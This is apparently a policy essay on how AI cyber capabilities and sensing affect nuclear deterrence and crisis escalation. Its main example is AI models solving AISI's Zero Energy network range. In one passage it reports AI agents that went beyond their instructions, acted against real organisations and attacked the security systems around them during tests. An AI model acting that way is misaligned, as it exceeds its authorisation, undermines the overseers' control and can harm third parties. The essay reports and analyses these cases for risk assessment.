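The April result comes from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, and the run counts for Zero Energy from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. (A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated fault.)

Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones and is also a different kind of test. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models had to find their own, which they did by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity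 test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median successful run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had already reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra from its own tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. A model qualifies if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In the tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and separately took full control of a hardened operating system.

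The security company Irregular tested AI models on challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top class, Elite. Astra can therefore break into some well-protected systems, but the best-protected ones may still be out of reach.

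### What simulated networks leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to detect and remove an intruder. On a real network, such a team would have 15 hours to detect a model that experimented for that long. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and used software without the latest patches.

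A mistake in the range's configuration also helped the models by letting them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep inaccessible, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the models would break in from outside, which is a large part of a real attack. AISI plans to fix the mistake and test models from both starting positions.

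Other omissions made the test harder than a real attack. The simulated company had no careless employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines common on real networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

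Military networks are harder to judge. Some have no direct connection to the internet, and their owners watch them closely. Others depend on civilian ports, railways and power companies, which are about as secure as any other business. An enemy that wants to delay an army may find it easier to attack a railway than a closely watched military network.

### Who gets the strongest models first

Companies try to keep defenders ahead by releasing their strongest cyber models in stages. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else gets a version that refuses many cyber requests. These restrictions may also block legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

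Staged release gains time only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this delay by testing two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

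GLM-5.2, for example, came out in June 2026. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but on the simulated networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The Chinese models were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

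Neither Chinese model had to match the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, so the gap could widen again. A July test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by the British institute and its American counterpart gives some support for this. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model still beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra at some point in 2027.

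Several months is enough time to search important software for flaws and repair many of them, but not to replace old equipment in power stations. Governments also build defences slowly. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is working on an AI-powered national defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

The lag applies only to models that anyone can download, and Chinese agencies may have stronger ones that they do not publish. British officials see staged release as a head start for defenders, but Chinese officials may see it as giving American agencies early access to a tool that can find flaws in Chinese networks, with no way for China to check that they use it only for defence.

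### Can a cyber attack win anything?

Two scholars gave good reasons, before the current models existed, to doubt that cyber attack would transform relations between major powers. Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), argued that the balance depends less on technology than on the skill and organisation of each side. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly. When she estimated the costs of Stuxnet, she concluded that the attack on Natanz had very likely cost the United States and Israel much more than the defence cost Iran. (She also thought that each side valued its goal at around a hundred times what it spent, so cost probably did not decide much.)

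Erik Gartzke, in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), argued that the damage from a cyber attack rarely lasts. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, for example, engineers restored it within hours. An attacker gains something lasting only if it uses the disruption to do something else, such as move troops. Cyber weapons are also poor tools for making threats. A state that reveals how it could break into a rival's network shows the rival what to repair, but if it reveals nothing, the rival may not believe the threat.

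AI weakens some of these arguments. Skilled people were a large part of the cost of an attack, but at $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 AI attempts on a network like Zero Energy. If a model can find new flaws cheaply, a state loses less by revealing one. It could demonstrate an attack to make a threat credible, let the victim repair the flaw and still have others. An attacker with many agents could also hit hundreds of targets at once, or return as soon as the victim recovers.

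$168 would not be enough to produce another Stuxnet, because its makers needed detailed knowledge of the machines in one Iranian plant and a way to test the attack's effects on them. A model that breaks into office computers supplies neither. Slayton's point about management also holds. The NCSC found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of real accounts. Better management would stop many of these attacks even if the attacker had an excellent model.

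Gartzke's main argument holds up best, because AI has so far done little to make the damage from cyber attacks last. The British government thinks AI tools probably enabled an attack on its Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026. The attack disrupted online services, but pensions and benefits continued as normal. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations without fundamentally changing their goals.

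Temporary damage from a cyber attack can still matter in a short war. If China attacked Taiwan, two days of confusion at American ports and airfields might help it a great deal. The cyber attack would be most useful just before the fighting began, while the flaws it relied on were still unrepaired. AI may therefore increase the advantage of striking first without enabling anyone to win a war by cyber attack alone.

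### Intruders whose purpose is unclear

Major powers routinely break into each other's networks, mostly to spy. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical British infrastructure to hostile states. Spying and sabotage require much the same access, as Ben Buchanan explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A state may enter a rival's network only to learn whether the rival is planning an attack, and the rival may take the intrusion as preparation for one.

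Finding an intruder in a military network is much more alarming in a crisis than in quiet times. In a hypothetical case, a government would find an intruder in its air-defence network nine times out of ten if a rival were about to attack, and three times out of ten if the rival were only spying. In quiet times, when the government puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, finding an intruder should raise its estimate to about 3 per cent. In a crisis, when it already puts the chance at 20 per cent, the same discovery should raise its estimate to about 43 per cent.

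AI could make states more or less likely to misread intrusions. Suppose it makes spying so common that governments find intruders nine times out of ten, whether or not an attack is planned. Finding an intruder would then no longer be evidence of an attack, and a government that had put the chance of attack at 20 per cent should keep that estimate. Officials under pressure may not reason that way, and real preparations would be harder to pick out. AI could also reduce the need to prepare in peacetime. States often break in early because getting into a protected network has taken months. A state confident that it could get in within a day might wait, leaving fewer intrusions for its rival to misread.

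Some networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Acton's 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement* gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect nuclear missiles but also help to defend against conventional ones. China might attack the computers that support those satellites to help its conventional missiles get through. The United States could reasonably fear that China was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike.

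Secrecy adds a further danger. Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), considered a state that has secretly found a way to disable a rival's nuclear command. It cannot reveal this, because the rival would then fix the weakness. The rival therefore continues to act as if its deterrent works, while the intruder acts as if it does not, so each expects the other to back down.

Governments may not even know what their own side is doing when they use AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. In 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI and AISI went beyond their instructions and acted against real organisations; AISI's *Incident Report* describes the AISI case. OpenAI afterwards tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56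 per cent of tests, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own model in a simulation modelled on a known incident. An agent inside a foreign military network would meet situations that nobody had thought to test.

An AI agent sent to copy files from a supply network might move into a nuclear command network because that was the quickest way to finish the job. Its owner would not have ordered this and might not know about it. The victim would see an intruder in its most sensitive system and have little reason to believe a denial. A channel for AI incidents, such as the one the United States and China have agreed to set up, would let the owner explain quickly, but the victim might not know whom to ask, since anyone can run an open-weight model.

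## AI and the survival of nuclear forces

A nuclear arsenal deters a first strike only if enough of it would survive one. Governments have protected their weapons by burying missiles in concrete silos, moving them on trucks, hiding them in submarines, and building more than an enemy could destroy. AI could weaken some of these protections, mainly by helping an attacker find hidden weapons. But the attacker would have to overcome all of the protections within minutes, and its chance of doing so is lower than it first appears.

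### The odds of a perfect strike

Suppose a country has 100 mobile missile launchers, and a surprise attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If each strike succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that no launcher survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Suppose the country also has twelve submarines, and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each. The chance of sinking all twelve is about 28 per cent, and the chance of destroying both forces completely is about 1 in 600. To have a 50 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, even without the submarines, the attacker would need a 99.3 per cent chance against each launcher.

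The launchers' fates are unlikely to be independent, though. If one program tracks all of them, a deception that works against it once may work everywhere. The table compares three attacks that each leave five survivors on average. In the second, the software works well four times out of five, and the attack then has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. Otherwise, decoys defeat the software and the chance falls to about 75 per cent.

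| What can go wrong | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Average survivors if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each launcher may escape by itself | 5 | 0.6% | About 5 |
| 20% chance that decoys fool the software | 5 | 72% | About 25 |
| 5% chance that the whole tracking system fails | 5 | 95% | 100 |

Correlated failures therefore make complete success much more likely, but they also make failure much worse. Neither the attacker nor the defender would know which row applies, because nobody can rehearse an attack on a rival's entire arsenal.

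Strategists disagree about how much it matters if five of a rival's missiles survive an attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the dispute in a November 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that an attack is pointless as well as dangerous if it leaves the rival able to destroy even a few cities. The United States has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that holds the second view might consider a strike even if it knew some missiles would survive, and its rival has to take that into account.

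### Silos stopped being safe without AI

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable. They argue that better accuracy has undermined hardened silos and that better sensors are undermining concealment. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

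If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and the warheads' misses are independent, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate. At the 1985 rate, the attacker would have needed about 49 warheads per silo to leave only two intact.

This change came from better missile guidance and more precise submarine navigation, and AI contributed little to it. Silo locations are already known, so recognition software has nothing to find. Silos' main remaining protection is that their owner can launch the missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive.

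Lieber and Press also warn that cuts in nuclear arsenals can be dangerous, because they leave an attacker fewer targets to destroy while the conventional weapons and sensors that threaten those targets improve. They still expect the strongest countries to keep their forces safe, but they expect weaker ones to struggle.

### Launchers on the road

AI threatens mobile launchers more directly than any other part of the nuclear arsenal. Software can sort through far more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can, as it did in the war with Iran. It also has many examples to learn from, since China parades its launchers through Beijing.

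A launcher can still drive away after the software finds it. Suppose it travels at 60 km an hour, and the attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive. If staff take half an hour to process the image and approve the strike, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 km of where it was found, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, the attacker needs roughly 180 warheads to cover that area. If software eliminates the half-hour delay, the launcher can be no more than 10 km away, and the attacker needs about 11 warheads.

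That is a large improvement, but attacking 100 launchers with eleven warheads each would still take 1,100 warheads. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Software cannot shorten the missile's flight, and the launcher can keep moving during that time. If it travels at 90 km an hour, the attacker needs 25 warheads per launcher instead of eleven. To use fewer, the attacker would have to keep watching the launcher during the flight and redirect the missile, or already have an armed aircraft or drone nearby.

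A country can cheaply make its mobile launchers harder to track by hanging netting over roads, parking in tunnels, moving under thick cloud and building decoy launchers. Russia has also developed a laser, Peresvet, that dazzles satellites to hide its mobile missiles. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) reports that Russia's defence minister said in 2019 that the laser was in service with at least five mobile missile divisions. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) argues that other scholars have vastly underestimated how hard tracking is because they implicitly assume that countries will operate their launchers badly.

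Mobile launchers are much easier to target in peacetime, when Russia and China keep them in garrisons and an attacker would not have to track them on the road. A surprise attack in peacetime is unlikely, but this vulnerability gives both countries a reason to disperse their launchers early in a crisis.

The closest recent test was Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves but only tens in the waves that followed. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. CSIS credits years of intelligence work, drones smuggled into Iran and precision strikes, so the campaign provides little evidence about AI. It does show that a well-prepared attacker can do far better than the United States did in 1991, when its pilots struggled to find Iraq's Scud launchers. But if Iran's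 missiles had carried nuclear warheads, leaving two-thirds of the launchers intact would have been a disaster for Israel.

### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than land-based launchers. Radio waves and light hardly penetrate seawater, so navies mostly rely on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the sea distorts it on the way. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

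AI could help find submarines by combining many weak signals: faint sounds, small disturbances that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and slight surface wakes that radar satellites may pick up. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects radar satellites, laser-carrying satellites and underwater drones to expose submarines on a large scale. He writes that some lasers can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather.

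Detecting one submarine in good conditions is much easier than following a fleet. If software searched 50 million square kilometres of ocean in 10 km by 10 km squares, and wrongly reported a submarine in one square in a thousand, each sweep would produce 500 false alarms and find at most twelve real submarines. A navy would have to send something to check each report before any submarine there moved on. Better software would reduce the false alarms, but the other side could add more by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

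Underwater drones could follow a submarine once it has been found. Most of today's drones lack the endurance, and they cannot communicate over long distances without revealing themselves. Nobody has publicly shown that any combination of these tools can track a whole fleet. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years.

The history of Soviet submarines is a reason for caution about that forecast. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Lieber and Press write that during some periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines, but for years its fleet had been less safe than outsiders believed. China may be in a similar position now. CSIS says that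 China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times, but these submarines are far noisier than American or Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters near China, from which even their newest missile cannot reach most of the United States.

### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker could try to prevent anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons instead of attacking the weapons themselves. America's nuclear command and communications network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, command aircraft and radio stations. AI could make mobile command posts easier to find. It would not help against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the bunker's location may already be known and it could survive a direct nuclear hit.

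Cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to affect the survival of nuclear forces. The British tests showed that models got much better at taking over simulated networks in 2026, but nuclear networks are among the best defended in the world, and parts of them may not be digital. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an intrusion would be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. A delay could still help an attacker that needed another hour to hunt for launchers. But relying on one would be risky, because the attacker could test its methods only on a copy of the network built from incomplete knowledge.

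Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to ensure retaliation after an attack on its leadership. Accounts of it differ, but in most of those cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Perimeter gave local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the general staff. Cutting the communications of a country with such arrangements might trigger the retaliation that the attacker hoped to prevent.

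### Intercepting the survivors

Missile defence matters most when combined with a first strike. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, credits the United States with 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. They could do little against hundreds of warheads. But if a first strike left only five missiles with one warhead each, the United States could fire eight interceptors at every warhead and have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, assuming misses are independent.

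Decoys change this result. If each of the five missiles releases ten decoys that look exactly like its warhead, the defender has 44 interceptors for 55 objects, and on average about three of the five warheads get through. AI could help by comparing data from several sensors to pick out the real warheads. But the software needs good data on the enemy's decoys to learn the difference, and the enemy can hide those decoys or change how they behave during tests.

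Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence programme, is meant to avoid the problem by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning and before they release anything. The interceptors would have to be in orbit. The general in charge puts the programme's cost at $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system of the kind Trump ordered. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that more than 60 per cent of this would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage ten targets at once. That is more than $70 billion for each of those ten targets. The CBO said that the system would not "be able to fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China, as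 quoted in Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

So many interceptors are necessary because each one circles the Earth and is nearly always too far from a launch to reach the missile. Stein and colleagues explain how to work out the number from how far away an interceptor can be and still arrive in time. This distance is the interceptor's speed multiplied by the time it has to fly, which is the missile's burn time minus the time needed to detect the launch and release the interceptor. If the missile burns for 190 seconds, detection and release take 30 seconds, and the interceptor flies at 4 km a second, the distance is 640 km.

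The table gives approximate results, using their method, for one interceptor within reach of each missile in the 110 silos at Hami, in western China. The 190-second burn is their estimate for the missiles there. The 100-second burn represents a faster-burning missile that China might build in response, which would carry a smaller payload.

| Time to release an interceptor | Interceptors needed if missiles burn for 190 seconds | Interceptors needed if missiles burn for 100 seconds |
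|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 33,000 | 200,000 |
| 30 seconds | 27,000 | 130,000 |
| 15 seconds | 23,000 | 90,000 |

AI would help here mainly by releasing interceptors faster. Cutting the release time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of interceptors needed against today's missiles by about 10,000. But if the attacker then switched to the faster missile, the number needed would nearly quadruple. A 15-second release also leaves practically no time for a human decision, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch.

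China and Russia could also destroy the interceptors. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended interceptors for about one-fortieth of what the interceptors cost. The anti-satellite weapons that China and Russia have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. Even without an attack, about a fifth of the interceptors would fall out of orbit or fail every year and need replacing.

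### If AI made weapons cheap

Pimpale accepts that all this is too expensive today, but argues that AI will lower the cost. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which here is the cost of an interceptor divided by the cost of the missile it is meant to stop. If AI reduces the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the ratio falls from 10 to 0.1. He expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and perhaps 100,000 orbiting interceptors that a disarming strike would need.

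Pimpale's figures make a tenfold cost reduction look difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and development is 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales are another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold reduction would also require the remaining costs (including materials, welding, assembly and launches) to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale points out that the price of many components is mostly engineering and testing. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand dollars. A more than threefold reduction is therefore possible, but a tenfold one is optimistic unless factories also become much cheaper.

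The saving also helps an attacker only until its rival can make the same saving. If China's AI is a year behind America's, China could soon build cheaper missiles and decoys too. The United States would have to put tens of thousands of objects into orbit before then, where other countries could see them. Software that finds launchers in images a country already collects is more worrying, because a rival might not notice the improvement.

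### Deception

AI can help hide nuclear forces as well as find them. Edward Geist, a scholar at the RAND Corporation, expects it to act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. A country could use AI to decide where to put decoys, when to move them and what radio traffic to fake, so that they behave like a real missile unit. It could also feed false examples to a rival's software if that software learns from satellite images.

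War on the Rocks' *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022) adds that AI could make launch platforms less dependent on radio links, which an enemy can jam or hack. Unmanned craft that keep watch for long periods could also reduce a government's fear of losing its forces in a surprise attack.

The country hiding its weapons has an advantage because it does not have to match its rival's AI. It only has to create enough doubt to deter its rival from attacking. Lalwani asks how a president would react to being told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on that claim, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk the country on that belief.

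Deception is less good at reassuring the country that uses it, because a government whose decoys had failed would probably never find out. A rival that could see through them would keep quiet. Each side may therefore fear that its own deception has failed even when it is working.

### China's position

Chinese analysts have worried for years about AI's effect on the survival of nuclear forces. Around 2019 Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* that better sensors and automatic target recognition could make nuclear forces much less survivable. She expected China and Russia to suffer most, because they rely mainly on mobile missiles. The side with better AI could judge how much retaliation to expect and would gain more options, while the other side's threat to retaliate would become less credible. But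 Cai also thought that better tracking could increase trust by making each side's forces more visible, and that better early warning could prevent an accidental launch.

CSIS applied a model published in 2020 by another Chinese scholar, Wu Riqiang, to an American nuclear strike on China. It found that none of China's silo-based missiles would survive in 2025. Even if China loads all its new silos by 2035, only two or three missiles are likely to survive. Mobile missiles do better if China has already dispersed them. In the 2030s at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. Each of those warheads would still be about thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

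These estimates assume that the United States can spare the weapons. If China fills 350 silos, the United States would need 700 warheads to aim two at each. That is nearly half the number New START allowed, and the United States also needs warheads to deter Russia. American cruise missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and a war over Taiwan might already have used up many of them. CSIS therefore considers an attack very difficult despite China's weaknesses.

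China's nuclear build-up is consistent with a fear of being disarmed, although it may have other motives, such as prestige. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China's deliverable warheads to increase from about 350 to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Silos are a poor choice for a country that worries about accurate missiles, unless it plans to launch on warning. Launching on warning requires a good warning system, and CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites.

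### Drones at the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had hidden in trucks and driven deep into Russia. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service had planned the operation for 18 months.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Ukraine claimed to have hit about 40 aircraft. CSIS cites experts who thought the attack might have damaged or destroyed up to 70 per cent of the strategic bombers that Russia could fly. But American officials told Reuters within days that about 20 aircraft had been hit and about ten destroyed. Even ten is a serious loss, because Russia will struggle to replace them.

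AI played at most a supporting role. Ukraine's security service said that pilots steered the drones remotely and that software took over when some drones lost their signal. How many hits depended on this software is unclear. The attack succeeded mainly because the trucks got close to expensive aircraft parked in the open.

Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers showed that a country without nuclear weapons can destroy part of a nuclear force with cheap conventional ones, though it did not come close to disarming Russia, which still had its silos, mobile missiles and submarines. Better homing software would make such an attack easier to repeat. Launchers in a garrison could be as exposed as bombers on a runway. Winter-Levy notes that a country that feared being disarmed could use the same method to preserve its ability to retaliate, by smuggling nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance.

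### When fear is enough

A government may feel threatened even if its rival has no real chance of disarming it. Suppose it thinks its rival has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of its 100 launchers, which gives a 0.6 per cent chance of losing them all. It also sees a one-in-ten chance that secret advances in AI have raised the rival's chance of destroying each launcher to 99.9 per cent. It should then put its chance of losing every launcher at nearly 10 per cent, with most of that risk coming from the possible secret advances.

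Cai describes how governments can act out of panic about being overtaken by an adversary, without asking whether a technology works. Pimpale expects governments to change their behaviour long before anyone builds a system that can disarm them. Governments have four main ways to respond, and each has a drawback.

A government can disperse its forces, but in a crisis this looks like preparation for an attack. Crews who have to drive faster and move more often will also have more accidents.

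A nuclear-armed state can plan to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, while one fired from a nearby submarine on a low path can cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. If detecting and confirming the attack takes five minutes, leaders have about 25 minutes to decide how to respond to the land-based missile and five minutes for the submarine-launched one. Launching on warning saves the missiles in the silos, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

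A state can let local commanders launch without orders from the capital, so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. But the size that helps a force survive an attack then also raises the risk of a mistaken launch. If each of 100 crews has a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is 9.5 per cent.

A state can also respond by building more warheads, which is the simplest option. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited how many the United States and Russia may deploy. If the United States adds warheads to cover China's new silos, Russia may see a larger threat to its own silos, and China may conclude that it has not built enough.

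*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate matters most. States with that confidence have little reason to automate their nuclear forces in dangerous ways, while those that fear a disarming strike may accept the risk. If that is right, the United States might be safer with China and Russia less worried about whether their own nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

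Some ways of protecting nuclear forces don't threaten other countries. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that can defend a missile field but not a city, and better protection for bombers at their bases. Neither would help the United States block retaliation against its cities, so they give China no reason to build more missiles.

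## How AI could speed up or misdirect a crisis

A government that is sure its nuclear weapons would survive an attack has no need to hurry in a crisis, but it can still end up in a war it does not want. Inadvertent escalation occurs when deliberate acts widen a conflict through effects on the opponent that nobody foresaw. AI could make it more likely in four ways: people may have less time to decide, autonomous systems may react to one another before anyone can intervene, officers may follow a machine's advice without checking it, and commanders may take bigger risks with uncrewed craft. All four can occur in the same incident, but they need different remedies. For example, more time to decide does not help officers who believe a false report and see no reason to check it.

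### An encounter at sea

Suppose an American and a Chinese destroyer are 40 km apart near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Each has sent ahead a crewless patrol boat carrying radar, a jammer and a few small missiles, and both navies let the boats defend themselves.

An American captain who would not take her own ship within a kilometre of a Chinese one might let an uncrewed boat go closer, because she is risking only money. If the Chinese captain does the same, the two boats could meet.

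The American boat switches on the radar that aims its missiles whenever an unknown vessel comes within 500 metres. The Chinese boat jams any radar that is aiming at it. The American boat treats jamming at close range as the start of an attack, so it fires. A naval lawyer could defend each rule by itself, but together they lead within seconds to a missile launch that neither captain ordered, and the Chinese boat sinks.

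Software on the American destroyer now reports with 90 per cent confidence that the Chinese ship is preparing to fire. The Chinese crew may only be taking precautions, and the software was trained without examples of a real battle between the two navies. But its warnings have been right all month, so the watch officer passes this one on without looking at the sensor data behind it.

A missile flying at 900 km an hour would take 160 seconds to cover 40 km. If the crew needs 100 seconds to identify it and prepare a defence, the captain has a minute left to decide what to do. If software does the same work in ten seconds, she has two and a half minutes. But China's software may leave her less time, because if she thinks the Chinese captain can go from a decision to a launch in ten seconds instead of ten minutes, she may not dare to wait for a call from her admiral.

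### Machines reacting to machines

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer described the danger of such loops in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Two swarms that monitor each other at close range in a crisis would have to react within seconds or risk destruction. If one swarm's software misclassified a glint of sunlight as a missile's flame, it could start an exchange of fire. Altmann and Sauer compared this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging before most of them recovered within the hour. Nobody could halt a clash between two navies and undo the damage the way a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel absurd trades.

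Two automated systems can escalate against each other without either malfunctioning. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers were offering a textbook on flies, and each used software that set its price from the other's. One charged slightly less than its rival, and the other charged about 27 per cent more. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until the book was listed for more than $23 million.

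Testing offers only limited protection. If each navy's boat has 20 programmed responses, there are 400 possible pairs of responses. Each navy can test its boat only against guesses about the other's responses, because both have good reason to keep their own secret.

*When Speed Kills* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked at the Pentagon, examines how the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control could affect crises. If leaders expect to lose a war fought at machine speed before they can react, they have a reason to strike first or to let their own weapons fire with less human control. They might do either even if no autonomous weapon had made a mistake. However, few commanders want a weapon that might start a war without their approval.

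*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia. The speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, much as a government might put its bombers on alert. An opponent could misread that signal. A single wargame can show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they would happen.

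### Trusting the machine too much or too little

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new and unreliable, and ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

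Petrov distrusted the machine partly because it was poor. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, gets worse when the machine is consistently accurate, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. For example, if a tool is wrong 100 times in a thousand and staff who know this catch 90 of the errors, ten get through. If a better tool is wrong only ten times in a thousand, but staff have stopped looking closely and catch just one error, nine get through, only one fewer than before.

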